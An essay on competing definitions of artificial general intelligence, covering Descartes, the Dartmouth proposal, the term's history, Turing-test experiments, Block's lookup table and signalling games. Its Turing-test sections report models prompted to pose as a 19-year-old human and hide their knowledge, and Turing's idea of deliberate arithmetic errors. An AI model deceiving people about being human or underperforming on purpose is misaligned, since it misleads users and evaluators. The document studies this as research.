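# Defining artificial general intelligence: conversation, the expression of meaning, or general problem-solving

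## What "artificial general intelligence" was meant to name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose intelligence is general, unlike a chess computer's, which covers one game. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by an organisation that tests AI systems, gives the common definition of AGI as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The word "general" causes disagreement. Two people can agree on everything a system does but not on whether it is AGI, because they differ over a question much older than computers, whether to judge intelligence by how well something talks or by what it can get done.

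### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied human actions as closely as possible. He thought two tests would still show that they were not human.

One was a test of speech. Descartes could imagine a machine that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out that it is hurt when you touch it in another. But he thought no machine could arrange words in varied ways to reply fittingly to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can.

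Descartes's second test was of action. A machine might do many things as well as a person, or better, but its failures at others would show that it worked from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He wrote that reason is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a mechanical part needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. He therefore judged it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for practical purposes, for one machine to have enough different parts to act in every situation in life as a reasoning person does.

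Conversation and general problem-solving already appear together here as marks of a mind. The speech test also contains a third idea that is easy to miss, the expression of thought. Descartes described speech as a way "to declare our thoughts to others", which is different from keeping up a conversation. Someone who shouts "Fire!" declares a thought without keeping up a conversation. So do the people in Descartes's example who are born deaf and unable to speak, and who invent signs to convey their thoughts to companions who have taken the time to learn them. Descartes treated the two abilities as one because he believed that only a creature with reason could have either.

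Descartes also wrote that "very little is required to enable a person to speak," and his argument about animals depends on this claim. Parrots and magpies can pronounce words, so their organs don't prevent them from talking. If the best parrot of its species had any reason, it should talk as well as the most stupid child. It doesn't, so Descartes concluded that animals have no reason at all. The inference is weaker in reverse, because if speaking takes very little reason, a machine's speech is evidence of only a little. Descartes could ignore this because he thought reason came whole, as part of a soul that no arrangement of matter could produce. If we drop that belief, a machine could pass either the speech test or the action test and fail the other.

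### The Dartmouth proposal

The argument behind the action test is that a machine would need a separate mechanism for each action, and there are far too many actions for that. The argument fails if a single mechanism can take on any number of arrangements, as a programmable computer can.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started from that property of computers in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name. They wrote that if a machine can do a job, someone can program a computer to simulate the machine. Computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but they thought the larger obstacle was that people did not know how to write the programs. They proposed a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough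 for a machine to simulate it.

The proposal lists using language and solving "kinds of problems now reserved for humans" as separate aims, alongside forming abstractions and self-improvement. The proposers hoped for a significant advance on "one or more" of them, so progress on one did not have to wait for the rest. They also treated language and problems quite differently, and their account of problem-solving does not depend on language. They considered a problem well-defined if a machine could mechanically check whether a proposed answer was valid. Trying every possible answer in order would solve such a problem, but very inefficiently, so they wanted a theory of efficient calculation.

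McCarthy and colleagues were more speculative about language. They suggested that much human thinking may consist of handling words by rules, some for reasoning and some for making conjectures. Forming a generalisation would then mean admitting a new word, together with rules for what follows from sentences that contain it. If that is right, teaching a machine to use language properly would do much to teach it to think, and the separate aims would partly merge. They admitted that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples.

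### How the name came about

Over the following decades, researchers made the most progress on single tasks. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* mentions chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving, and notes that such systems show intelligence only within their own domains. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess, symbolized this approach.

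The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried that a country with fully automated factories and armies could rearm faster than its rivals could respond. Such a country would need a replacement for the human brain, so he defined AGI as systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from organizing a mine to planning a battle. He added that the systems need not be conscious, or have any other competence "not strictly relevant to their application". Under this definition, conversation therefore matters only where the job requires it.

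Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and the phrase entered circulation when other people came up with it again, as Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were putting together a book about ways to build powerful AI, meaning systems that could do many kinds of thing at least as well as people. Their working title was "Real AI", which they knew would annoy other researchers by implying that those researchers' AI was fake. Goertzel asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, partly because that term implied that other AI was weak, even though Deep Blue was strong at chess. "Strong AI"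 also already had a meaning in philosophy, where it concerns whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

Goertzel also liked the term's echo of psychology's "g factor", the supposed common ability that explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The association has a drawback, since psychologists dispute what that finding means. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in machines or people. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but for related reasons are poor long-term planners. Goertzel partly agrees. He thinks no real intelligence will ever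 be totally general, but some can be more general than others, which is enough for the term to be meaningful.

The name made it easier for AI researchers to say openly that they wanted to build general intelligence. In Muehlhauser's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled discovering at a first workshop in Bethesda in 2006 how many researchers had this ambition but hid it for fear of their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, objected to the label. She told Scientific American that it served as "a pejorative" for everybody else's research, and she pointed out that many of the supposedly narrow projects, including game-playing, later contributed to progress in machine intelligence.

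Companies later adopted the term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have said they intend to build it. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI originally provided that Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, but the clause did not define AGI. The two companies replaced this arrangement with fixed dates in April 2026. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president spoke of AGI that September as having arrived, without tying the statement to any definition.

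Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term "a vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the finances of the people trying to build it, and they cite Mark Zuckerberg's remark that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". This is a fair description of how executives use the term, but it fits the earlier history less well. Gubrud's definition is fairly exact, and he wrote it as a warning, with nothing to sell. The people who now disagree about AGI also often have something definite in mind, but they mean different things by the term.

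### What a large language model is

Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Its makers train it to predict the next piece of text, using passages from an enormous body of writing. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training program adjusts the values to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. The program repeats this step many times. To write something, the trained network produces probabilities for the next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

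Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that predicting text requires considerable knowledge of the world the text is about. To continue "In June the nights in Oslo are very", for example, it helps to know something about latitude as well as grammar. Developers usually then train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems, and they let it use other programs for tasks it does badly. METR attributes recent improvement to scale (more computing power, more data, larger networks) and to better algorithms.

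Deep Blue acted well in one domain, chess, but could not discuss it. An LLM, by contrast, starts with language, and its other abilities grow out of that training or are added to it. Descartes expected machines to fail both of his tests, so how much we can infer about intelligence from language was a side issue for him, but it is now the main issue.

### Criterion, evidence and route

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "test" for several different things, which driving can illustrate. The *criterion* for being able to drive is handling a car safely in whatever traffic turns up, and anyone who can do that can drive, by definition. A driving licence is *evidence* of the ability. It makes the ability likely, but someone who had memorised one examiner's usual streets might hold a licence and drive dangerously everywhere else. Lessons are a *route* to the ability. They usually produce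 drivers, but some people learn without them, and sitting through them isn't enough to make someone a driver.

Language could be related to general intelligence in three ways. General intelligence might consist in the use of language. Fluent conversation might be a sign of it, as in Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. Or training on language might be a way to produce it, whatever it consists in. An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others, but people often confuse them. Goertzel noticed one form of this confusion. He told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI tended to tie the goal to a favoured method of reaching it, and he wanted his conferences to keep the two apart.

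The strength of a test result as evidence of general intelligence also depends on who takes the test. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, because these abilities tend to come together in people. A program may be able to answer the exam questions and do little else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that a machine with a given score on a standardised test may not be able to do what a person with the same score can. David Rein of METR similarly warned in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that passing the bar exam or the medical boards guarantees little about expert performance in messy real conditions. By contrast, if general intelligence consists in meeting a criterion, anything that meets it qualifies, however it works inside.

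### Generality and level

A system's generality, meaning how many kinds of thing it can attempt, is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any living mathematician, but it has almost no generality because it can only do arithmetic. A ten-year-old can find her way home, explain the rules of a game and patch up a quarrel, though she does none of it brilliantly. Musser contrasts calculators with the first LLMs, which were barely articulate but would attempt nearly anything that could be put into words.

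Descartes also saw that excelling at one thing does not prove reason. He remarked that a clock made of wheels and weights measures time more exactly than we can with all our skill. If that proved reason, the clock would have more of it than we do, yet he did not think it had a mind.

Recent usage has blurred the range of tasks a system can attempt with the standard it has to meet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superhuman intelligence, or consciousness, or even a soul. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". A definition of AGI has to specify both a range and a standard, because neither determines the other. Someone who says a system is "not AGI yet" may mean that it cannot attempt whole kinds of task, or only that it attempts them all and does some of them badly.

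The three definitions examined here each propose a criterion for general intelligence, and a supporter of one can accept the others as evidence of general intelligence or as routes to it. Under the first, a system is generally intelligent if it can hold a conversation as a person would, replying appropriately to whatever comes up throughout. Under the second, it must be able to express meanings to others, and under the third, it must be able to reach goals in many different situations, including ones that nobody prepared it for.

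## Holding a conversation as the test

In the 1960s the linguist and anthropologist Dell Hymes introduced the term "communicative competence" for what speakers know beyond grammar: when to speak, what to say to whom, and how to say it. He objected to Noam Chomsky's narrower use of "competence" for knowledge of grammar alone. Someone at a funeral who answers "How are you?" with a full medical history may make no grammatical mistake but has still misjudged what to say.

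Communicative competence, as a standard for machines, has a weak and a strong version. A system meets the weak version if its replies are fluent and fit what the other person has just said, which is enough for small talk. The strong version requires it to keep up with any subject that an expert questioner raises, over a whole exchange. Keeping up means following the questions, reasoning about them and using explanations, as a bright layperson would. It can't mean matching the expert, because no human could do that in every subject.

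### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a game played by a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman by exchanging typed messages with them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and may lie, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In what most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator instead has to say which of two correspondents is human and which is a machine.

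Turing chose typed conversation because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, and because questions and answers can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess endgame. The witness spends thirty seconds on the sum and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not mention the error there, but he later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would expose it.

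Turing also compares the game, without the second witness, to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks a student who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The student says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the student replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Each question depends on the answer before it, so the student cannot prepare the whole exchange.

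This is a case for the strong version of communicative competence. Turing's forecast sets a much lower standard. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. In that time, such an interrogator is unlikely to get as far as the examiner does.

Turing called his game a "criterion", but it is doubtful that he meant thinking consists in playing it well. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and wanted to replace it with the game. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, objects that someone could equally propose replacing the question with a test of computing square roots, which we would reject because it has too little to do with thinking. We therefore need some idea of what thinking is to tell whether Turing's replacement is any better.

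Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's and so lose the imitation game, but held that we need not worry about this if a machine wins. He treated winning as sufficient to show thinking, but not as necessary for it. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that Turing, who designed one of the first chess programs, would surely have believed that a program could act intelligently without being able to speak. McDermott also quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that asking whether machines can pass is not the same as asking whether they think, but "near enough for our present purposes". On this reading, Turing offered the test as very strong evidence of thinking, so anyone who defines general intelligence as the ability to converse goes further than he did.

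### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, was the first program to make people wonder in practice about conversation as a test. It imitated a psychotherapist. The philosopher Ned Block describes its few methods in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The program looked for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. It swapped pronouns, turning "You don't agree with me" into a question about why you think it doesn't agree with you. It stored some sentences containing "my" and brought them back when a later message had no keyword. When none of these methods applied, it gave a stock reply, such as asking who the psychiatrist was.

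Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA privately. People still call the tendency to see a mind behind a program's replies the "ELIZA effect". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a conversation in which the user pretended to be Hamlet. The program repeated an earlier comment that happened to shed light on what the user had just typed, and the user exclaimed that he had never thought of that. The idea was interesting, but it came from the user's knowledge of the play.

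ELIZA had a trace of weak communicative competence and none of the strong kind. A therapist is a convenient role for such a program because therapists can answer a question with a question and don't need to know anything about the patient's job or home town.

### The 2025 experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, first tested language models with a simpler version of the test, in which a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games when it was given its most successful set of instructions. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they did so in 54% of games. In both studies, judges took ELIZA for a person 22% of the time and recognized real people as human only about two-thirds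 of the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that the 54% result shows only that developers can tune an AI system for a very simple version of the test, at which human judges do badly.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to the three-party form of the test. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. This form is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. The 284 participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They played 1,023 usable games, half of which had eight messages or fewer.

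GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied recent news and facts about the experiment. The other set added a persona, a rather introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. It also told the model that it had no "expansive world knowledge" and shouldn't pretend to. ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, were included for comparison. The software delayed every reply to imitate reading and typing.

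The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the AI system as the human being. Guessing would give 50%.

| System | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
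| GPT-4o | basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators cannot pick out the human significantly more often than they would by guessing. By that standard, both models passed with the persona. Inattentive interrogators would have produced the same result, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they were paying at least some attention. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than they chose the real person, which is well beyond what a pass requires.

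The persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate, from 36% to 73%, though it gave the model no new ability to reason and told it to hide most of what it knew. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than the actual person next to it. This argument is stronger about seeming human than about intelligence, because the person also had only a few short messages in which to show intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves describe the test as one of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence.

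ELIZA's score supports them on this. It did as well as GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4o can write a working computer program or explain a tax form, and ELIZA can't do either, so a test that tracked intelligence would have given them very different scores. Some interrogators were no doubt careless, but others had reasons for thinking ELIZA was human, such as that it was sarcastic or that an AI would not be so rude. By 2025 people expected a chatbot to be helpful and well informed, and ELIZA was neither. For the same reason, interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. What it takes to pass therefore changes as people get used to new machines, which makes passing an awkward definition of intelligence.

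Later experiments have given mixed results. In Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether a less widely spoken language and a local culture would help people unmask a model, but they did not. Judges gave 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided in 36 games, which are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. People did better in group chats, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026). The AI participants' messages there were on average more than three times as long as people's, and their shorter messages looked much more human. Length probably helped give the models away, and the persona of 2025 had removed that clue. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a spoken version, human judges were right about 73% of the time. Turing deliberately excluded voices from the game, so this result is weaker evidence against the models' conversational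 ability than it seems.

Knowing about chatbots doesn't reliably help people detect them. It was associated with better detection in the 2023 study, but *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses transcripts from the three-party experiment to test AI judges, notes that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference in that experiment. However, participants reported their own knowledge, and even an expert can't tell much from eight messages.

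### Block's lookup table

Better judges and more time would solve many of these problems, but Block argues that even with a perfect judge, intelligence would still not consist in conversation. He thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are, so he removed the judge from the definition. He supposes that we can define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's impressions, and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He says "capacity" so that the definition covers people who are paralysed or prefer to play dumb, and "any" so that a run of lucky answers does not count.

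His argument against this improved definition goes as follows.

1. In a typed conversation of fixed length, say an hour, there are only finitely many things the two parties can type.
2. A huge team with unlimited patience could therefore, in principle, record every possible conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might decide what one particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
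3. A very simple machine could use this record to reply sensibly to anything. It therefore has the capacity that the definition asks for.
4. The machine is not intelligent.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The machine in the third step replies by matching the conversation so far against recorded ones, without working anything out. When you type a sentence, it finds all the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out its second line. After you reply, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types out the fourth. A more compact version stores the record as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing you might type at each point.

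Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it produces is one that somebody on the team thought of and wrote down. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly on both boards, but we stop admiring him once we learn how he does it. Block says that if engineers instead built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its programmers'.

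McDermott thinks the fourth step is too quick. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind, and we are willing to call it intelligent. Another program might then automatically convert it into a giant table that gives exactly the same replies, without anyone having thought of them in advance. The table is an optimised version of the first program, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it whatever mental states we granted to the original. He argues that it would be a mistake to look only at the trivial program that searches the table and ignore the table itself.

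This weakens the comparison with a toaster, but it helps the definition less. We would want to know where a table came from before deciding whether it was intelligent, and two tables with different histories could produce the same conversation. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, disputes a different point, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. John Searle's Chinese room, the other famous objection to Turing's test, concerns whether a program that handles symbols by rule understands them.

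### Could anyone build the table?

The obvious objection is that the table would be too big. An exchange of 1,000 characters, about half a page, might use 30 symbols (the 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks). Each character has 30 possibilities, so there are 30^1000 possible strings, or about 10^1477, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, or one yes-or-no choice, but counting only strings that look like English still leaves about 2^1000, or 10^301. Block estimated that there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, supposing that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour has room for a hundred of them.

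Shieber asks how long a machine could hold a conversation if its table filled the universe. Suppose one bit could be stored in every region of space about 10^-35 metres across, the smallest size physics allows. A cubic metre would then hold about 10^105 bits, and the part of the universe that could affect us would hold at most 10^184, which Shieber rounds up to 10^200 to be safe. The number of possible conversations doubles with each bit, so a table of that size would run out after about log2(10^200) bits, which he puts at around 670. At one bit per character, this is 670 characters, or roughly 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute. Even if the universe could store 10^1000 times more than this estimate, the table would run out after about 800 words.

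Shieber later also allowed for the time signals take to cross such an enormous store, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, or about 18 seconds under a stricter physical bound on storage.

A machine with a much smaller table might still, by luck, be asked only questions that it has answers for. Shieber addresses this by treating the test as a random sample of all possible sequences of questions. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to no more than half of those sequences. The chance that it replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of the sample shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. It is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences, and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

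LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the 2025 experiment, has 405 billion adjustable values. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. By the same measure, a complete table of that size would cover only about the first 43 characters of a conversation, or eight or nine words. So the model isn't looking up its five-minute conversations in a complete list, though it could still be piecing together remembered fragments.

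Block answers the complaint about size by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, a machine with that capacity but no intelligence would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. So if such a machine is logically possible, the definition is wrong, whether or not anyone could build one. Shieber accepts this. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the point again in February 2026, in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about an article in *Nature* arguing that AGI already exists. He called the size of the table "beside the point", because the example was always about concepts.

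Maudlin and Block are right about the criterion if we accept that at least one such table would be unintelligent. Shieber's reply defends only the use of conversation as evidence. We trust fingerprints as evidence even though two people could in principle have the same print. As McDermott reports, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing needed his claim to be true only in the actual world, where nobody will ever meet Block's machine.

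Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which the lookup table can't show, because they are not lookup tables. His argument about evidence is better. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that people had spent years making imitation apples and that some might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. Engineers have trained language models on human writing, so human-sounding talk from a model deserves a closer look than the same talk from a person. This leaves open whether a close enough look could be sufficient, although Maudlin would not accept output alone, however good.

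### Five minutes with a stranger, or days with experts

A system that passes a five-minute test with ordinary questioners has weak communicative competence. It can stand in for a stranger in a short chat, and Jones and Bergen point out that this is enough to matter for fraud and for jobs that consist of brief conversations. It can do this without much general intelligence. Shieber assumed in his calculation that the questioner may ask anything, but small talk is far more predictable. Block suggested that a program with a modest set of prepared conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble.

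Suppose instead that specialists questioned a system for several days, each on their own subject. A chess player could set it positions, and a mathematician could give it a proof with a subtle mistake. Someone could explain a card game invented that morning and then play it with the system by message. Rapaport, borrowing a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this kind of questioning "aggressive probing", as opposed to "friendly conversation". Prepared replies and evasions would run out almost at once. If a system kept up throughout, that would be strong evidence of general ability, at least in tasks people can do by typing. Jones and Bergen mention longer tests and expert interrogators as future work.

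A test in which experts converse with a system would have to drop the requirement that the system pass as human. A model that could discuss organic chemistry, Roman law and Finnish grammar in one afternoon would know too much to pass, just as Turing's machine would add too accurately. That wouldn't show a lack of intelligence, so the experts would learn more by asking only whether the system could keep up with them.

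If an interrogator asks a system to find the mistake in a proof or learn a card game, the system passes by solving those problems. The conversation carries the questions and answers, much as handwriting does in a mathematics exam. Strong communicative competence is a convincing sign of general intelligence largely because it takes so much problem-solving, so defining general intelligence by it includes most of the third definition, general problem-solving. It leaves out whatever an interrogator cannot check by typing. Turing let his witnesses boast about their strength or heroism because nobody in the game could ask them to prove it.

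## How little it takes to express a meaning

Keeping up a conversation may take a lot of intelligence because it can turn to any subject, but a single message can be enough to express a meaning. A diner who catches the waiter's eye and scribbles in the air has asked for the bill, even if the two could not have talked about anything else. If general intelligence were defined as expressing meanings to others, the standard might therefore be very low, though how low depends on what counts as expressing a meaning.

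### What smoke means and what people mean

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) separated two uses of the verb "mean". One is natural meaning, as when we say that smoke means fire or that a child's spots mean measles. If the child doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Grice's example of the other use was the bell on a bus, where three rings meant that the bus was full. The rings still mean this if the conductor has made a mistake and there are empty seats. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody means anything by spots.

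Grice then asked what it takes for a person to mean something. Intending to make someone believe something is not enough. If you leave another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect him, you don't mean anything by the handkerchief. Nor is it enough to act openly, since a child who feels faint may let its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she draws her own conclusions, without telling her anything.

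Grice compared a photograph with a drawing to show what else meaning requires. Suppose you show Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident, so your intention makes little difference. If you draw the scene instead, he will learn something from it only if he realises that you are trying to inform him and not just doodling. By Grice's definition, then, a person who means something intends to produce an effect in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Bennett (2023) starts from this definition in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* to argue that language models mean nothing by what they write.

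An act that fits Grice's definition is a *thick* expression of meaning. A *thin* expression of meaning is a signal that reliably carries information which others act on, whatever goes on inside the sender. The argument that expression takes little intelligence is about the thin kind:

1. To express a meaning in the thin sense, a sender only has to produce signals that carry information reliably enough for a receiver to act on.
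2. Very simple learners can come to do this by trial and error, without any idea of what they are doing.
3. Those learners have almost no intelligence, and none that is general.
4. So the ability to express meanings in the thin sense is not sufficient for general intelligence.

### A code that nobody designed

The evidence for the second premise comes from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players win if the receiver chooses it. The signals have no meaning at the start, so any meaning they gain must come from how the players use them.

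Lewis's players were rational people who kept using a code because each knew what the other would do. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, notes that the model had limited influence among philosophers who wanted a natural explanation of meaning, because its players already had thoughts about the world. Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, a draft of his 2010 book, replaced them with players that simply tend to repeat what has worked.

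The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the game with Robert Newman, the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston. British troops are equally likely to come by land or by sea. Newman can see which way they are coming and wants to warn the colonists, but he and the colonists have not agreed on any signals. He can hang one lantern or two, and the colonists can guard the road or the shore.

The sexton has two urns, one for land and one for sea. Each contains a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". He draws a ball at random from the urn that matches what he has seen and sends that signal. The colonists have an urn for each signal, containing a "road" ball and a "shore" ball, and they draw from the urn for the signal they see. If they guard the right place, each side puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind. If not, they just put the balls back. The number of balls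 of each kind represents the strength of a habit, and neither side needs to know that it is playing a game with anyone.

At first the chance of success is one half. The first few rounds might go like this:

| Round | Troops come by | Signal | Colonists guard | Result | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | land | one lantern | road | success | 51.4% |
| 2 | sea | one lantern | road | failure | 51.4% |
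| 3 | sea | two lanterns | shore | success | 55.6% |
| 4 | land | one lantern | road | success | 58.7% |

After round 1, the land urn has two "one lantern" balls and one "two lanterns" ball, and the colonists' urn for one lantern has two "road" balls and one "shore" ball. If the troops come by land, the chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 for one lantern plus 1/3 × 1/2 for two, or 11/18. If they come by sea, it is 1/2 × 1/3 plus 1/2 × 1/2, or 5/12. The average is 37/72, or 51.4%.

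Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, give a general formula. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of "one lantern" and "two lanterns" balls in the land urn, and *c* and *d* the same numbers for the sea urn. The colonists' urns don't need separate letters, because every success adds a ball for the same pairing on both sides. The chance of success is then

1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / [2(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)].

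A square can't be negative, so the players never do worse than guessing. The first success also influences later ones. Once the colonists tend to go to the road when they see one lantern, that signal tends to fail when the troops come by sea, as in round 2, so the sea urn is more likely to gain "two lanterns" balls. If the first success had paired one lantern with the sea, the opposite code would have had the advantage.

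Skyrms also measures how much information a signal carries by how far it shifts the probabilities of the states. For each state, we multiply its probability given the signal by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the original one, then add up the results. At first, one lantern leaves land and sea at one half each, so it carries 0 bits. When every urn holds ten balls for the emerging code and one against it, the players succeed 83% of the time and a signal carries about 0.56 bits. At a hundred to one, the figures are 98% and 0.92 bits. With a perfect code, one lantern raises the probability of land from 1/2 to 1, so it carries one bit, the most a signal can carry about two equally likely states.

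In 2009 Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds in this simplest game tends to 1, and that each of the two possible codes is equally likely to emerge. This was not obvious, because the players could also be in balance while communicating nothing. If the sexton hung up lanterns at random and the colonists ignored them, neither could do better by changing alone. They showed that this balance is unstable, and that the randomness of the draws eventually moves the players away from it.

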